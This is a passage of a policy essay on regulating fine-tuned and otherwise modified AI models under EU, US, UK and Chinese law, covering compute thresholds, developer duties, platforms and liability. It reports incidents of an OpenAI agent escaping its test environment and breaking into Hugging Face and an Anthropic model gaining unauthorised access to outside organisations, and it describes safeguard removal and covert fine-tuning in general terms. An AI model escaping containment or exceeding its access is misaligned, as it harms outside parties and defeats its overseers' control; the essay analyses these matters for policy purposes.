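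It made the threshold relative to treat people who modify large and small models equally. Training on the same thousand documents takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters, so a fixed limit would cover some changes to large models but exempt the same changes to small ones.

The European Commission also wants to protect small developers. It says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases and that the vast majority can build on existing models without excessive burden. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and calls the rule primarily forward-looking because modifiers are likely to use more compute over time.

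A compute trigger is a reasonable way to decide who should update a model's paperwork, because a company that has added trillions of tokens knows things about the model that the original developer doesn't. It is a much weaker way to find dangerous modifications. In March 2025, four months before the guidelines came out, Williams and colleagues had already objected that compute triggers in general miss changes that need little compute, such as removing safeguards, that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary, and that developers can arrange their training to stay below it.

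Another drawback of the relative threshold is that it is highest for the models that took the most compute to train, which are generally the most capable. Someone who modifies a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train can use 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before crossing the threshold, more than it took to train the 70-billion-parameter model above. Applying the same fraction to every model makes sense if the aim is to measure how much a model has changed, but the same small change can be far more dangerous in a more capable model.

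Scaffolding and merging need no further training, so they use almost no training compute and hardly count under the criterion. As worded, the criterion also compares each modification's compute with the original model's, so several modifiers in a row could each add 30% without any of them exceeding the threshold.

Under the guidelines, the one-third threshold is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether there is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who stripped the safeguards from a model with systemic risk had changed that risk significantly, however little compute it took. The published answers weaken that argument because they tie provider status specifically to the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a definitive interpretation.

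The European Commission promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market change. In May 2026, its web page for the guidelines still had only the July 2025 text, and no later revision is known.

### When a modifier changes what a system is for

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program for sorting job applications. The rules for a system depend mainly on its purpose. Systems with certain sensitive uses are "high-risk", and their providers' duties include managing risks, preparing technical documentation and assessing whether the system complies with the law.

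Article 25 of the Act can move these duties to someone else in the supply chain. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. A substantial modification is one that the original compliance assessment didn't foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

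This rule doesn't depend on compute, so it can cover the medical company where the one-third rule doesn't. A chatbot that explains general health information is probably not high-risk. But if the company intends the chatbot to diagnose patients, it may be a medical device, and an AI medical device that needs certification by an outside body is high-risk. The company would then be the system's provider because it built the product and put it on the market, even if it had not fine-tuned the model.

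The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of Article 25. When a modifier takes over as provider, the original provider loses that status for the modified system but must give the modifier enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and how the system fails, and provide targeted access for testing. These are the things a small company is least able to produce for itself.

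But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious provider has every reason to do so. The modifier then still has all the duties of a provider but no right to the original provider's help under this paragraph. A separate paragraph requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, and it doesn't exempt general-purpose models released under open-source licences. It is not obvious how an open-weight developer would make such agreements with thousands of strangers, except perhaps through the licence.

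The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The guidelines could settle whether fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a safeguard counts as substantial modification, which would matter a great deal to firms like the medical company.

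### Bans on particular purposes

A law can forbid a purpose that is harmful enough. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems, often called "nudification" apps, that create realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The ban on supplying such a system applies if the system's purpose is to create the forbidden material. It also applies if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so someone who makes lawful pictures with a poorly protected generator does not break it.

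The phrase about significant modification divides responsibility between the original developer and the modifier. If users can get forbidden images out of a standard generator with a clever prompt, its developer needs better safeguards. If they must first retrain it substantially, the developer probably complies with the ban, and a modifier who retrained it for that purpose falls under the ban's first part. The regulation doesn't define how much modification is significant, so it is unclear whether training a deepfake variant of one person counts, since this is quick and cheap but does change the model's weights.

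This ban tracks the harm much better than the one-third rule does. A good consumer graphics card performs very roughly 10^14 operations a second, so the 15 minutes it takes to train such a variant amount to about 10^17 FLOP at most. The lowest of the Commission's thresholds is hundreds of thousands of times higher. A person who trained an image model to undress strangers would therefore never become the provider of a general-purpose model under that rule, but the ban applies regardless of compute.

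Even so, the ban may not reach the anonymous deepfake maker. Under the Act, a system is supplied on the EU market only if this happens in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and a hobbyist's pseudonymous upload probably does not qualify. The ban on use applies to "deployers", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II* defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The ban also covers AI systems, while the hobbyist may upload only model weights. It is therefore best suited to businesses that sell nudification as a service. Prosecutors would often need criminal law to reach private individuals, and the European Union left that law unchanged.

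In February 2025, the United Kingdom's government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence was five years in prison. Williams and colleagues describe the offence as criminalising models optimised for this purpose. Because it covers adaptation and possession, the police wouldn't have to prove that a suspect had produced a particular image with the model or traded commercially.

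Such an offence needs an exception for testing, because otherwise a company would risk committing a crime by checking whether its own model produces illegal images. The EU's ban on systems for child abuse material allows for this by recognising legal defences in national law, including for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

Bans on modifying models for a specific harmful purpose avoid most of the burden that worries opponents of regulation. No legitimate business, for example, needs a tool for making sexual images of people who haven't consented. Bans on general abilities are much harder to write. Knowledge of chemistry or software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and someone who improves a model in either area can usually state a lawful purpose.

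### Fine-tuned models in American and Chinese law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated large-scale modifiers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Anyone who did that much fine-tuning would have had a developer's duties, while the original developer would have remained partly responsible for smaller changes.

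The bill's fine-tuning threshold was 30% of its main threshold, which is close to the EU's one third, but it was a fixed number that would have applied however large the original model was. The extra cost condition would also have let modifiers fall outside the law as computing became cheaper. Neither feature would have helped address the removal of safeguards for $200.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is narrower. It applies to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. The definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that the person has used or intends to use, so someone who fine-tunes another developer's model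 apparently doesn't have to count that developer's compute. The medical company's fine-tuning run would fall short of the threshold by a factor of more than two million.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own frontier model, but the law largely does not cover modifications made by others.

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act was not written with small modifiers in mind, but it took an unusual approach to distilled models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from these by knowledge distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. It set no separate threshold for ordinary fine-tuning. Governor Kathy Hochul signed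 the act that December after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to SB 53.

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public. Under its 2023 interim measures, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The assessment includes tests of whether the model refuses forbidden questions. An application that calls a model already on file can use a lighter registration process, but a company that retrains a model before offering it to the public generally needs the full filing. The measures do not cover a company that keeps the model for internal use.

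The filing system comes closer than any of the American thresholds to testing a model after it has changed, and it doesn't require measuring compute. It also gives the state broad control over what chatbots may say, so other countries can't simply copy it. It depends on the provider having a public service that officials can block, so it has little effect on a person who downloads the weights and works at home.

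### What modifiers could owe, and who would check

A covered modifier doesn't need to have all the duties of the original developer. Williams and colleagues list possible duties, from light to heavy: registering with an authority, updating the original's documentation, reporting incidents, testing the modified model, and restoring safeguards that the change has damaged. They want the duties to fit the size and kind of change. A modifier might only have to show that the new model stays within the original's safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

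Aviation regulators already work this way. In the United States and the EU, anyone who wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. The applicant must test the new part and show how it affects the rest of the aircraft. Minor changes, which don't appreciably affect things like weight, strength or reliability, face lighter requirements, and an extensive redesign may need a completely new certificate. Similarly, the medical company could rerun the original developer's safety tests and report any differences.

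The comparison is limited, however, because the aircraft already had a certificate and a known standard to meet, while most AI models have no equivalent. Far fewer companies also modify aircraft than modify AI models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A regulator can keep track of a few hundred original models, but modified versions are far more numerous. Qwen models alone gain about 200 new derivatives a day, so spending one hour on each would take about 25 people working eight hours a day, including weekends.

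A law that covers more people than its enforcers can check may backfire. Williams and colleagues expect that some small firms would leave the market because they couldn't afford to comply, and that others would ignore the rules because they are unlikely to be caught. Honest firms would then bear most of the cost, and customers would move to large companies with legal departments. The quality of safety cases and of their review may also suffer, because there may not be enough experts to write good ones for thousands of modifiers, and the regulator would have less time to read each one.

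The EU has tried to ease this burden for high-risk systems. Under the Digital Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, can use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. This reduces paperwork, but it doesn't make the tests cheaper or help a firm that lacks access to the original developer's data.

With direct rules, a regulator can act against a dangerous modifier without going through the original developer, and well-meaning firms know what to check. Light duties such as registration would also give governments information they now lack, including how many modifiers there are.

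### A test based on safeguards and knowledge

Williams and colleagues sketch a way to keep the number of covered modifiers small, for use if harm from modified models shows that direct rules are needed. A regulator would ask up to three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier is not covered.
2. Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, the modifier is covered.
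3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the modifier is covered as well.

The first question keeps the rules from spreading to models that nobody had considered dangerous enough to regulate. The second needs no compute threshold, so it can cover someone removing a model's refusals for $200. Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption where the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. A developer might offer evidence like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, although a regulator would probably want someone else to repeat the tests.

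The third question is a backstop for changes that make a model more dangerous without touching its safeguards. Signs of such a change could include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest setting the compute threshold for modifications very high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under the law. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk, this would be 10^24 FLOP. Compute would be one sign among several, so staying below the threshold would not guarantee an exemption.

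Covered modifiers would have to register with the authority and explain which model they changed, how they changed it and what they intend to do with it. They would also have to show either that the change doesn't raise risk to an unacceptable level or that they have dealt with the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment.

The medical company is the difficult case. It didn't knowingly weaken anything, so it passes the second question. The answer to the third depends on what counts as a reason to believe. If knowing that fine-tuning in general can damage safeguards is enough, the third question covers nearly everyone who fine-tunes a regulated model. If it isn't, the company has an incentive not to check for damage. A narrow duty to rerun a short set of safety tests would remove this incentive, and the company would need to register only if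 the results were bad.

Warnings from original developers create a similar problem. A developer that fears lawsuits could warn against every kind of fine-tuning, and each warning would bring more harmless modifiers under the rules. The regulator would have to give weight only to warnings that identify a particular change and provide evidence that it is dangerous.

The test does little about the deepfake maker. A law aimed at the most powerful models may not cover the image generator, in which case the test stops at its first question. Even if the law did cover it, an anonymous uploader wouldn't register. A ban based on purpose suits this case better.

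The test would be most useful against people who openly publish language models without safeguards. Hugging Face has roughly 3,500 original models of this kind, few enough for a small team to compare with a register, starting with those based on regulated models. An official would only need to prove that the maker had deliberately removed the safeguards and failed to register, not that the model had hurt someone. The rule would also have to cover republishing, because the people who make compressed versions don't alter any safeguards themselves but make someone else's altered model easier to run.

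## Duties on original developers for changes made by others

Duties on the original developer apply to far fewer companies than rules for modifiers, and they apply earlier, because rules for modifiers take effect only after someone has made a dangerous change. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need such duties. The possible duties they list cover testing, safety margins, monitoring, customer checks, limits on modification, licence terms and information sharing.

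In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to inform companies that build on it. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation and incident reporting. Both articles are general, and most of the detail on modification is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. The Code's safety chapter (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) covers only models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The image generator in the deepfake case is probably outside the chapter's scope.

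### Testing the modified model and leaving a margin

Before release, a developer can fine-tune its own model as an attacker or customer might, then measure what the changed model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The Code commits its signatories to similar work. They must try to bring out a model's full abilities, using methods such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra tools, and their testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. They must also check whether safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning. Normally they must have independent evaluators test the model as well, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or they search properly and find nobody qualified.

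Such tests can miss techniques that modifiers invent after release. The Code also focuses on hostile changes. Although it tells signatories to make their tests match how they expect customers to use the model, it doesn't expressly include fine-tuning the model on harmless data and checking whether it still refuses dangerous requests, a test that would have warned the medical company.

A safety margin allows for changes that the tests didn't cover. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it scores 60% on a test of skills useful for biological weapons. If fine-tuning typically adds 15 points, a model that scores 50% at release could reach 65% after modification. The developer would therefore need to set its limit at release no higher than 45%.

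Williams and colleagues call this allowance a buffer, and suggest a larger one for developers who permit riskier modifications. The Code requires a margin that accounts for later improvements, tests that underestimated the model, and disabled safeguards. The Code doesn't give a number, and choosing one is difficult because the gains from modification vary widely between techniques and tests.

The margin also shrinks as modifiers find better methods. Signatories must revise their safety report when further training, new tools or more computing power during use materially changes what a model can do. For their most capable models, they must normally also update the report every six months. If an update reveals a higher risk, the company can add safeguards to a hosted model, but with an open-weight model it can only apply the lesson to the next release.

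### Monitoring fine-tuning and checking customers

Williams and colleagues suggest requiring developers who offer fine-tuning on their own servers to check for training data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for signs of damaged safeguards. A developer that found either might have to withdraw access, tell the regulator, or both. Many developers say they already monitor their customers in some way, so the requirement would partly hold less careful developers to the same standard.

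This would help the medical company a great deal if it used a hosted model. The host could run the same short safety test before and after each fine-tuning job and send the company the results, so nobody there would need to know that harmless data can weaken refusals.

Harmful fine-tuning is much harder to catch when the attacker hides it. Williams and colleagues mention covert fine-tuning, in which an attacker teaches the model a secret code and then trains it on harmful material written in that code. A scan of the data finds nothing obviously dangerous, and the finished model behaves normally until someone writes to it in the code.

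The Code requires signatories to gather information about a model's abilities and effects after they release it. Suggested methods include monitoring software repositories, public forums and known malware, and recording breaches of the model's use restrictions. A company can also use these methods for an open-weight model, but it will find only the modifications that people publish or discuss.

Customer checks are meant to stop dangerous people from fine-tuning models at all. A developer might verify who the customer is, what they want to build, and whether they have broken the rules before. Williams and colleagues note that checking for past violations would need some kind of central register, because a customer banned by one company could otherwise go to another. The Code lists restricting access to vetted users as one example of a safeguard, but does not prescribe how to vet them.

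The EU already requires buyer checks for some chemicals, such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide, that have ordinary uses but can also go into homemade bombs. Under a 2019 regulation, sellers of these restricted explosives precursors must verify a business customer's identity, trade and intended use, and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

For AI, full checks on every customer would be excessive. A developer could let anyone fine-tune a weak model, or make minor changes to a strong one, and ask for identification only for riskier work. A front company with a plausible website might still pass the checks, and the deepfake maker would avoid them by downloading an open-weight model.

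### Limiting what modifiers may change

A developer can also ban certain modifications for all customers. Williams and colleagues' examples include a ban on fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, unless the developer carries out additional checks. That cap would be 15,000 times the compute the medical company used to modify its model. It might stop a customer from adding major new abilities but, like the EU's compute trigger, would miss the removal of safeguards, which takes little compute. Limits on the type of data, or a requirement that the modified model pass a safety test before anyone can use it, would be more relevant to that risk.

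The Code is stricter about release than about particular modifications. If a company judges a model's systemic risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It may have to delay the release, tighten the licence or usage restrictions, or withdraw or recall the model. The Code also suggests releasing a model in stages, for example by keeping the weights private at first and widening access as evidence accumulates.

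Restrictions that bind only the original developer create a loophole. Williams and colleagues describe a company that is barred from training on a dataset, so it sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data. They suggest placing responsibility on whoever has economic control over the development, regardless of which legal entity does the work.

### Licence terms and whether they survive

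A licence can forbid dangerous modifications or state the limits within which the developer considers a change safe. It can also determine who pays if something goes wrong. Williams and colleagues would require developers to write such terms and enforce them. A developer that hosts its model can do this simply by closing an account. If the model is open-weight, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person behind it and go to court, possibly in another country.

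The terms often disappear before that. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from 1.6 million Hugging Face models into 140,000 software projects on GitHub. When a model passed into an application, the application's licence replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms 35.5% of the time. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that modified models also tended to have more permissive licences than the models they came from, often in violation of the original terms.

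These studies measure what people wrote in their licence files. A restriction may still bind someone legally after its text has disappeared, and carelessness probably explains much of the drift. But a modifier who sees only a permissive licence has no reason to look for a restriction on a model two generations back. Some open-weight models also start with few restrictions. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people modify the model for almost any purpose.

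Licence terms therefore work best on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. The medical company would probably read and follow a clause requiring it to retest the model after fine-tuning. A person who publishes a model called "uncensored" is unlikely to care about the licence.

### Sharing information with modifiers

The developer could tell modifiers which safeguards the model has, which kinds of fine-tuning damage them, and which tests to rerun. This takes little extra work once the developer has done the testing, and it addresses the medical company's problem, which was that it lacked this information.

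Article 53 requires part of this, because a provider must give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do. But the open-source exemption applies here too unless the model has systemic risk, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Companies like the medical firm are quite likely to start from an exempt model, so they may have no legal right to the information, even though they have the weights and could act on it.

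The EU has also made it easier for companies further down the supply chain to report problems. The Code requires signatories to tell modifiers how to report serious incidents to the signatories or to the authorities. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened a complaints channel for downstream companies. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), they can complain if they believe a model's provider has failed in duties such as documentation or cybersecurity.

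Publishing a precise account of how to break a safeguard also helps people who want to break it. Developers can avoid most of this risk by publishing the test and the general finding while keeping the exact training recipe private.

### Why open-weight release changes the duties

With a hosted model, the developer can make a mistake, notice it and correct it. With an open-weight model, most of the useful work has to happen before release:

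| Duty | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release and after each fine-tuning job | Before release, and afterwards only on published versions |
| Safety margin | The developer can add safeguards if the margin proves too small | Must cover everything people may do with the weights |
| Monitoring | Covers training data, use and results | Covers only what people make public |
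| Customer checks | Possible for each account | Possible only if the developer restricts downloads |
| Limits on changes | The developer can enforce them technically | Depend on how well built-in protections resist tampering |
| Licence terms | The developer can close the account | The developer must go to court |
| Information | Can go directly to each customer | Can accompany the download, if later copies keep it |

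Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties would be impractical for open-weight models. They propose a general duty for developers to identify modifications that could raise risk to an unacceptable level and to guard against them where feasible, with some freedom to choose measures that suit how they release the model. For an open-weight developer, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few measures that can remain effective after extensive fine-tuning.

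The Code applies the same principle by requiring safeguards robust enough for the way the company plans to release the model. Read strictly, this means a company can't rely on refusals to make an open-weight model acceptable, since anyone can easily remove them. It would have to show that the model is safe enough without them. The Code's cybersecurity duties, by contrast, end when a company publishes the weights, because published weights no longer need protection from theft.

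Duties on hosted models also lose some of their effect as open-weight models catch up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

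If these estimates are right, strict control of fine-tuning on the best hosted models keeps a dangerous ability out of general circulation for only a few months, unless developers of open-weight models also take precautions. A few months can still help, for instance by giving people time to repair software flaws before more attackers can find them. The short gap between hosted and open-weight models also affects the Code's cybersecurity commitments, which don't apply to any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. A company might be able to claim this exemption soon after releasing a model, although average benchmark scores don't establish which of two models is more capable in a particular field.

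### What hosting platforms could do

Once the weights are public, a site that distributes a modified model may have more control over its spread than the company that trained the original. Such a site can remove a model, ask uploaders to name the original and its licence, or run a short safety test on its most downloaded models. A company that runs open-weight models on its own servers can also monitor fine-tuning and check customers.

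Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage platforms to adopt guidance for modifiers, but they don't develop the idea. It looks feasible on Hugging Face, where a small share of repositories accounts for nearly all downloads. Many makers of models without safeguards also advertise them that way, yet *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the site had flagged few of these models. Hugging Face could therefore do more without new technology.

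The legal basis for requiring platforms to remove modified models is weaker. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept and process reports of illegal content. A model made to generate fake nude images of strangers might qualify as illegal content, but a language model that has only had its refusals removed usually doesn't. A government that wants platforms to remove such a language model would have to change the law or persuade them to do it under their own terms of service.

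Removing models from one site also moves some of them to others. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that depict real people. In July, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about one for every seven "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai in December 2024. Other copies may have gone to smaller sites or private collections, but the ban probably made such models harder for casual users to find.

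Platforms could limit this movement by sharing digital fingerprints of the files they remove. But a fingerprint only identifies exact copies, and even compressing a model changes its fingerprint, so platforms would still have to check models' names, descriptions and behaviour.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal talks with companies and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. As Stan notes, refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

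The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and companies whose models have systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

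Two incidents that summer led to more pointed questions. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Its new requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for further details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response.

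On 11 September, a Commission spokesman also said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the AI Office was preparing its first formal cases and might open them in December or January.

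Both incidents involved the companies' own agents, and legal experts dispute whether the Act covers them. They are little guide to how the AI Office would treat a developer whose model became dangerous after someone else modified it. The office has not publicly said how much hostile fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand. A recall would also have a different effect in such a case. It could remove a hosted model from the European market, but it would only stop official distribution of an open-weight model.

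Much depends on whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to European leaders objecting that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations and calling for the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. If this access allowed fine-tuning, the experts could repeat a developer's worst-case tests. That takes skilled people, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

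### Objections and replies

A developer that is responsible for other people's modifications has a reason to forbid them. It gains only a small fee from a typical fine-tuning customer, but could face a large fine if one customer does something terrible. Williams and colleagues accept that this could block many useful changes. Regulators can reduce this danger by asking for precautions against specific, foreseeable modifications instead of punishing the developer for every bad outcome. The Code takes a similar approach by tying the required effort to the size of the risk and encouraging methods that reduce biological danger without unduly limiting useful medical work. But it doesn't penalise a company for refusing harmless modifications, so developers still have more reason to refuse too much than too little.

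Monitoring raises a privacy problem. The medical company's training data consist of conversations between doctors and patients, and a host that inspects the data may see details that patients never agreed to share. Williams and colleagues also worry that companies would store chat logs for long periods to prove compliance. Automated scans and short retention periods would help. The host could also rely more on testing the finished model, since nobody has to read the conversations to check whether the safeguards have weakened. Such tests can miss covert fine-tuning, so a regulator has to decide how much privacy to give up for a better chance of catching a small number of skilled attackers.

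The duties could also strengthen companies that are already powerful. A developer with a legal reason to inspect and refuse modifications can use it against a customer that is becoming a competitor. A regulator could require written reasons for refusals and allow appeals, but these disputes are slow, and a small firm may run out of money before one is resolved. Compliance costs are less worrying, because the strictest EU duties apply to few companies and the Code allows simpler methods for small ones.

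The sharpest disagreement concerns open release. In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) compares AI developers to an artist who must pay for any harm done by works based on the original, and to a carmaker who must prevent terrorists from using its cars. Under such rules, the artist would publish little, and the carmaker would sell only if it could strictly control the buyer. Howell argues that requiring developers to anticipate and monitor every use has the same effect on AI, because they can comply only by always keeping the model under their control.

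This is a good argument against making developers responsible for everything that happens downstream, but Howell overstates what European law requires. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, and developers who follow the Code take precautions suited to how they release the model. Similarly, a carmaker can't control the driver but still has to make its brakes hard to disable by accident. For most open-weight models, the EU requires only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

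The objection is stronger for the most capable models. If a model would pose an unacceptable risk without its refusals, and no other protection survives fine-tuning, a company that follows the Code can't publish the weights. The duty is then, in effect, a ban on open release. Opponents can fairly point out that this would hurt outside researchers, who use open weights to study models, and small companies, which use them to avoid depending on a few suppliers. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2024) makes the related argument that regulators should consider the additional risk of an open model compared with closed models and existing technology, and that duties that seem neutral can burden open developers much more than closed ones.

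That comparison can support either side. Keeping a model closed achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one without safeguards, but the first such release makes the ability permanently available. Supporters of limits can therefore focus on models that would be the first to make an ability openly available, and accept open release for the rest. A staged release would let the developer keep the weights private while outside experts try to modify the model, then publish them once the tests are reassuring or other open-weight models have caught up. With the present gap of three to seven months, the wait might be fairly short, provided that the developers catching up don't skip the tests themselves.

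## Liability when a modified model causes harm

When direct rules and upstream duties fail to prevent an injury, liability law decides who pays for it. At least two parties have shaped a modified model, and each can blame the other.

Suppose the medical company's chatbot runs on a clinic's website, and a patient asks about taking far more than the safe dose of a painkiller. The original model would have refused and told him to see a doctor. The fine-tuned model answers, he follows its advice, and he suffers liver damage. He could sue the company, the original developer or both.

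### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and that this caused his injury. American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution for which

**B < P × L**

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that retesting the chatbot would have cost the company €2,000 and prevented a 1% chance of a €500,000 injury. P × L is then €5,000, so the company should have run the test. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but they weigh the same things.

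After several years of published experiments, the company would have a poor excuse if it replied that it did not know fine-tuning could weaken refusals, though that excuse was reasonable in 2022. A claim against the original developer would probably focus on whether it tested how well the safeguards held up under ordinary fine-tuning and warned its users.

Under strict product liability, the patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured him, but the manufacturer has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. This is much better for the patient than having to prove carelessness, because he doesn't have to find out what the engineers did. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, while an injured person can't. But legislatures and courts developed these rules for physical goods, and lawyers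 have long disagreed about whether they cover software.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), now defines software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It lists AI systems as an example of software, but not AI models or their weights. A court may therefore have to decide whether a file containing only weights is software or a digital file, which the directive excludes.

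Several parties can be liable for the same modified model:

| Party | When it is liable | Most relevant way out |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the final product | It developed the defective product or put its name on it | Science could not yet have discovered the defect |
| Substantial modifier | It substantially changed a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplied it commercially | The defect is in a part that the change did not affect |
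| Maker of a component | Its component was defective and made the final product defective | The defect arose after release, or the final product's design caused it |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month | It names one in time |

A modification is substantial if it counts as substantial under product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must meet two conditions. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. The directive's introductory recitals treat a changed risk profile as enough by itself, but the binding article requires both conditions.

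This definition fits general-purpose models badly because their developers expect people to fine-tune them. A developer whose risk assessment covers medical fine-tuning has arguably foreseen the medical company's change, so the change would not be substantial. The company would still be liable because it developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name. The rule on modifiers therefore matters less for businesses that build products than for someone who changes a finished AI system and passes it on.

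The modifier's special defence is also weaker for AI than for machines. Someone who replaces the brakes on a used lorry can show that the steering failed for unrelated reasons. Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, and O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored suppressed knowledge about an unrelated subject. A modifier would therefore struggle to prove that any part of the model was unaffected.

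The patient could also sue the original developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer would answer that its model refused such questions at release, so the defect arose later. The patient's best reply is that a safeguard is defective if it disappears under the kind of fine-tuning that the developer invites. The directive supports him to some extent, because a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But the developer could say that a model sold for adaptation is safe enough if it comes with clear instructions to retest it. I expect the outcome of many lawsuits about modified models to depend on how courts resolve this disagreement.

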